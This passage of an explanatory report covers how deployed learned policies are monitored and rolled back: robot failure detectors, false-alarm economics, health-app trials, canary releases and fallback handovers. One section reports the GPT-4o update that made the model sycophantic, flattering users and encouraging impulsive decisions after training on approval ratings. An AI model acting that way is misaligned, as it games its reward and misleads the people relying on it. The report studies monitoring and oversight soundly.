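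In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break a policy's internal activity into parts they can name, such as "gripper closing next", and raise an alarm when the pattern differs from that of successful runs. The table compares their results with those of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who tested a simple monitor that checks how long ago the arm last moved noticeably.

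| Detector and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed: named features, simulation | 99% | 3% | Median 10 steps after the failure began |
| Ahmed: named features, real stove task | 8 of 11 | 1 run | Median 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal: lack of movement, first policy, simulation | 88% | 7% | Step 133 of 220 on average |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal: lack of movement, second policy, simulation | 52% | 7% | Step 129 of 220 on average |

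In the stove task, the operator usually stopped the arm about two seconds after things went wrong, so the alarm came at roughly the moment of failure. In a second real task, stacking cups, the detector caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first. The stove result also comes from the best version of the detector, and the main version did not clearly beat chance on the robot.

Monitors can also score misleadingly high in simulation because failed runs often last until a time limit. In the *RESCUE* tests, a detector that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly by the end of each run. The lack-of-movement monitor's score fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, when only the early part of each run was considered.

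### Whether an alarm is worth obeying

An alarm prevents a failure only if the robot can still recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of a simulated robot every few steps, then restarted it many times from each saved point. They either let the policy continue or first ran a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm paused, put down its object if necessary and backed away. Only 14 of one policy's 66 failures had a saved point from which continuing gave at least a 50% chance of success. Adding the recovery routine raised this to 34. The last such point came at a median of step 64, before the monitor's average alarm at step 133.

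They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if every alarm stops the robot and starts the task again. In simplified notation,

break-even false-alarm rate = (p / (1 − p)) × (d × S / F)

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures caught, S is the cost saved by a correct alarm and F is the cost of a false one. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the time cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. For the first policy in the table, p was 0.137, d was 0.88, S was about 0.09 and F about 1.24. The break-even rate was therefore 1%, but the real rate was 7%, so obeying the monitor cost more than ignoring it. Even a perfect detector that spotted every failure immediately could afford only about 3%.

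Failures in these tests wasted time but broke nothing. If each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, S would be about 1.09 and F about 1.40, because a restarted run might do damage too. The break-even rate would rise to about 11%, and acting on the same monitor's alarms would be worthwhile. The result is therefore a reason for caution about monitors where failures do little harm, and it applies less to a server room or a car.

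### Two health trials

Many problems in the first weeks are unrelated to how well the policy chooses actions. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of phone apps whose policies kept learning while in use. Oralytics encouraged 79 people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well, for 70 days each. MiWaves was meant to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults, for 30 days each. In both trials, the policy decided twice a day whether to send each person a message.

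The teams sorted possible faults by severity. Red faults, such as sending far too many messages, could harm participants' experience or ruin the data. Yellow faults stopped the policy from learning or personalising its choices. Green faults only had to be recorded so that statisticians could allow for them later. In MiWaves, the software emailed staff about red faults automatically, while Oralytics staff checked for them by hand because they had run out of development time.

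Neither trial ever detected an unreasonable number of messages. The faults lay mostly in the surrounding software:

- The Oralytics program crashed twice and lost contact with its database three times.
- The server in MiWaves ran out of memory twice, which crashed the learning program. The team added more memory and an automatic warning, which later went off once.
- On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed fraudulent participants without telling the learning program. It then gave some people decisions meant for others until the teams fixed the fault within a day.
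- Some Oralytics participants received blank schedules because another program did not wait for the policy's output. Staff noticed that few people had messages scheduled.

Oralytics and MiWaves both had fallbacks. Every morning, Oralytics stored a 70-day schedule on each phone, so participants still had a slightly outdated schedule after a crash. If the program could not build a personalised schedule, it chose each message by a coin toss. It left missing or corrupted data out of the next update. MiWaves also used a coin toss when its policy was unavailable, and kept the previous policy if an update failed.

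Deciding by coin toss is an acceptable fallback for a toothbrushing reminder but not for a chiller. A plant could more easily adopt the practice of keeping the last good policy and excluding bad data. Even in the trials, fallbacks could not recover a decision that the database had failed to save, and a check for too many messages in a week could find the problem only after the week was over.

### Releasing software to a few users first

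Software companies often give a new version to a small random group of users first, in a *canary release*. A second random group uses the old version at the same time, so a busy evening or a network fault affects both groups alike. If the new version produces more errors, for example, the company stops the release and restores the old one, as *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) explains.

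Lindon and colleagues added sequential tests to this process at Netflix. In one release, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In another, videos took longer to start, and the test detected this after 65 seconds. The company's earlier tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. The new tests compare the whole distribution of waiting times, because a version can make a few users wait far too long without changing the average. Plant engineers could compare whole distributions of temperatures too, since the hours above the limit can increase while the average stays the same.

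Netflix can detect faults in seconds because its users generate events quickly. A single plant cannot run two controllers at once, but it can alternate them by day and compare their shares of the violations. Lindon and colleagues point to a test of this kind, from *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), for event rates that change over time. If the controllers have equal time and are equally safe, each should cause half the violations, even if a heatwave raises the total. In the running example, the bad policy would cause 10 in every 11. A gambler betting on that share would have more than 20 times the starting stake after six violations in a row from the new policy, or about four calendar days. Driverless taxi companies are better placed because they can run old and new software in the same city on the same day.

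### When the watched measures look good

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a language model then used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests of the model's behaviour before launch had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

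Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to approval from users in the trial. That approval was weak evidence, because the update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial measured similar ratings. A policy that learns to win approval will score well on a measure of approval, even in a well-designed test. A cooling policy rewarded for low energy use and monitored only through the energy bill would have the same problem.

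The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people during those days, but it would not have corrected the measures. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good.

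### When the fallback fails

Some machines have no safe state within reach. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a drone will fall if it switches off its motors in mid-air, and a humanoid halfway up a staircase may fall if it freezes. A recovery routine can also make matters worse. In the *RESCUE* tests of a deliberately weakened policy, 51 of 87 failures had a point from which continuing gave at least an even chance of success, but only 41 had a point from which the recovery routine did. Operators therefore need to test the fallback, starting from situations likely to trigger an alarm.

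People need time to take over. The operator in the stove task was watching the arm and still needed about two seconds to stop it. In two seconds, a car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres. If a plant engineer needs half an hour to respond at night, the policy makes only six decisions in that time, and the delay is short compared with the 1.8 days the alarm takes to go off. If a reactor is overheating, though, half an hour may be too long, and an automatic shutdown has to act first.

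The incumbent may also take over in a state it never had to handle. Suppose the new policy switches off two chillers just before a hot afternoon, and the alarm then returns control to the old rules. Because of the two-hour rule, those chillers may have to stay off for up to 24 more decisions. If the water is too warm throughout, that adds up to 24 violations to the 5 that came before the alarm. Many conventional controllers keep a running sum of past errors. If that sum kept growing while the controller was disconnected, the controller may move the valves too far when it takes over.

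Operators can return control while the incumbent can still cope by setting the alarm to trigger on near misses or on the number of available chillers, as well as on violations. Wendl and colleagues go further and check before each action whether their cautious policy could still take over safely. Operators can also practise the handover on mild days, from gradually more difficult states, and count violations in the hours after it. Luo and colleagues left those hours out of their energy comparison.
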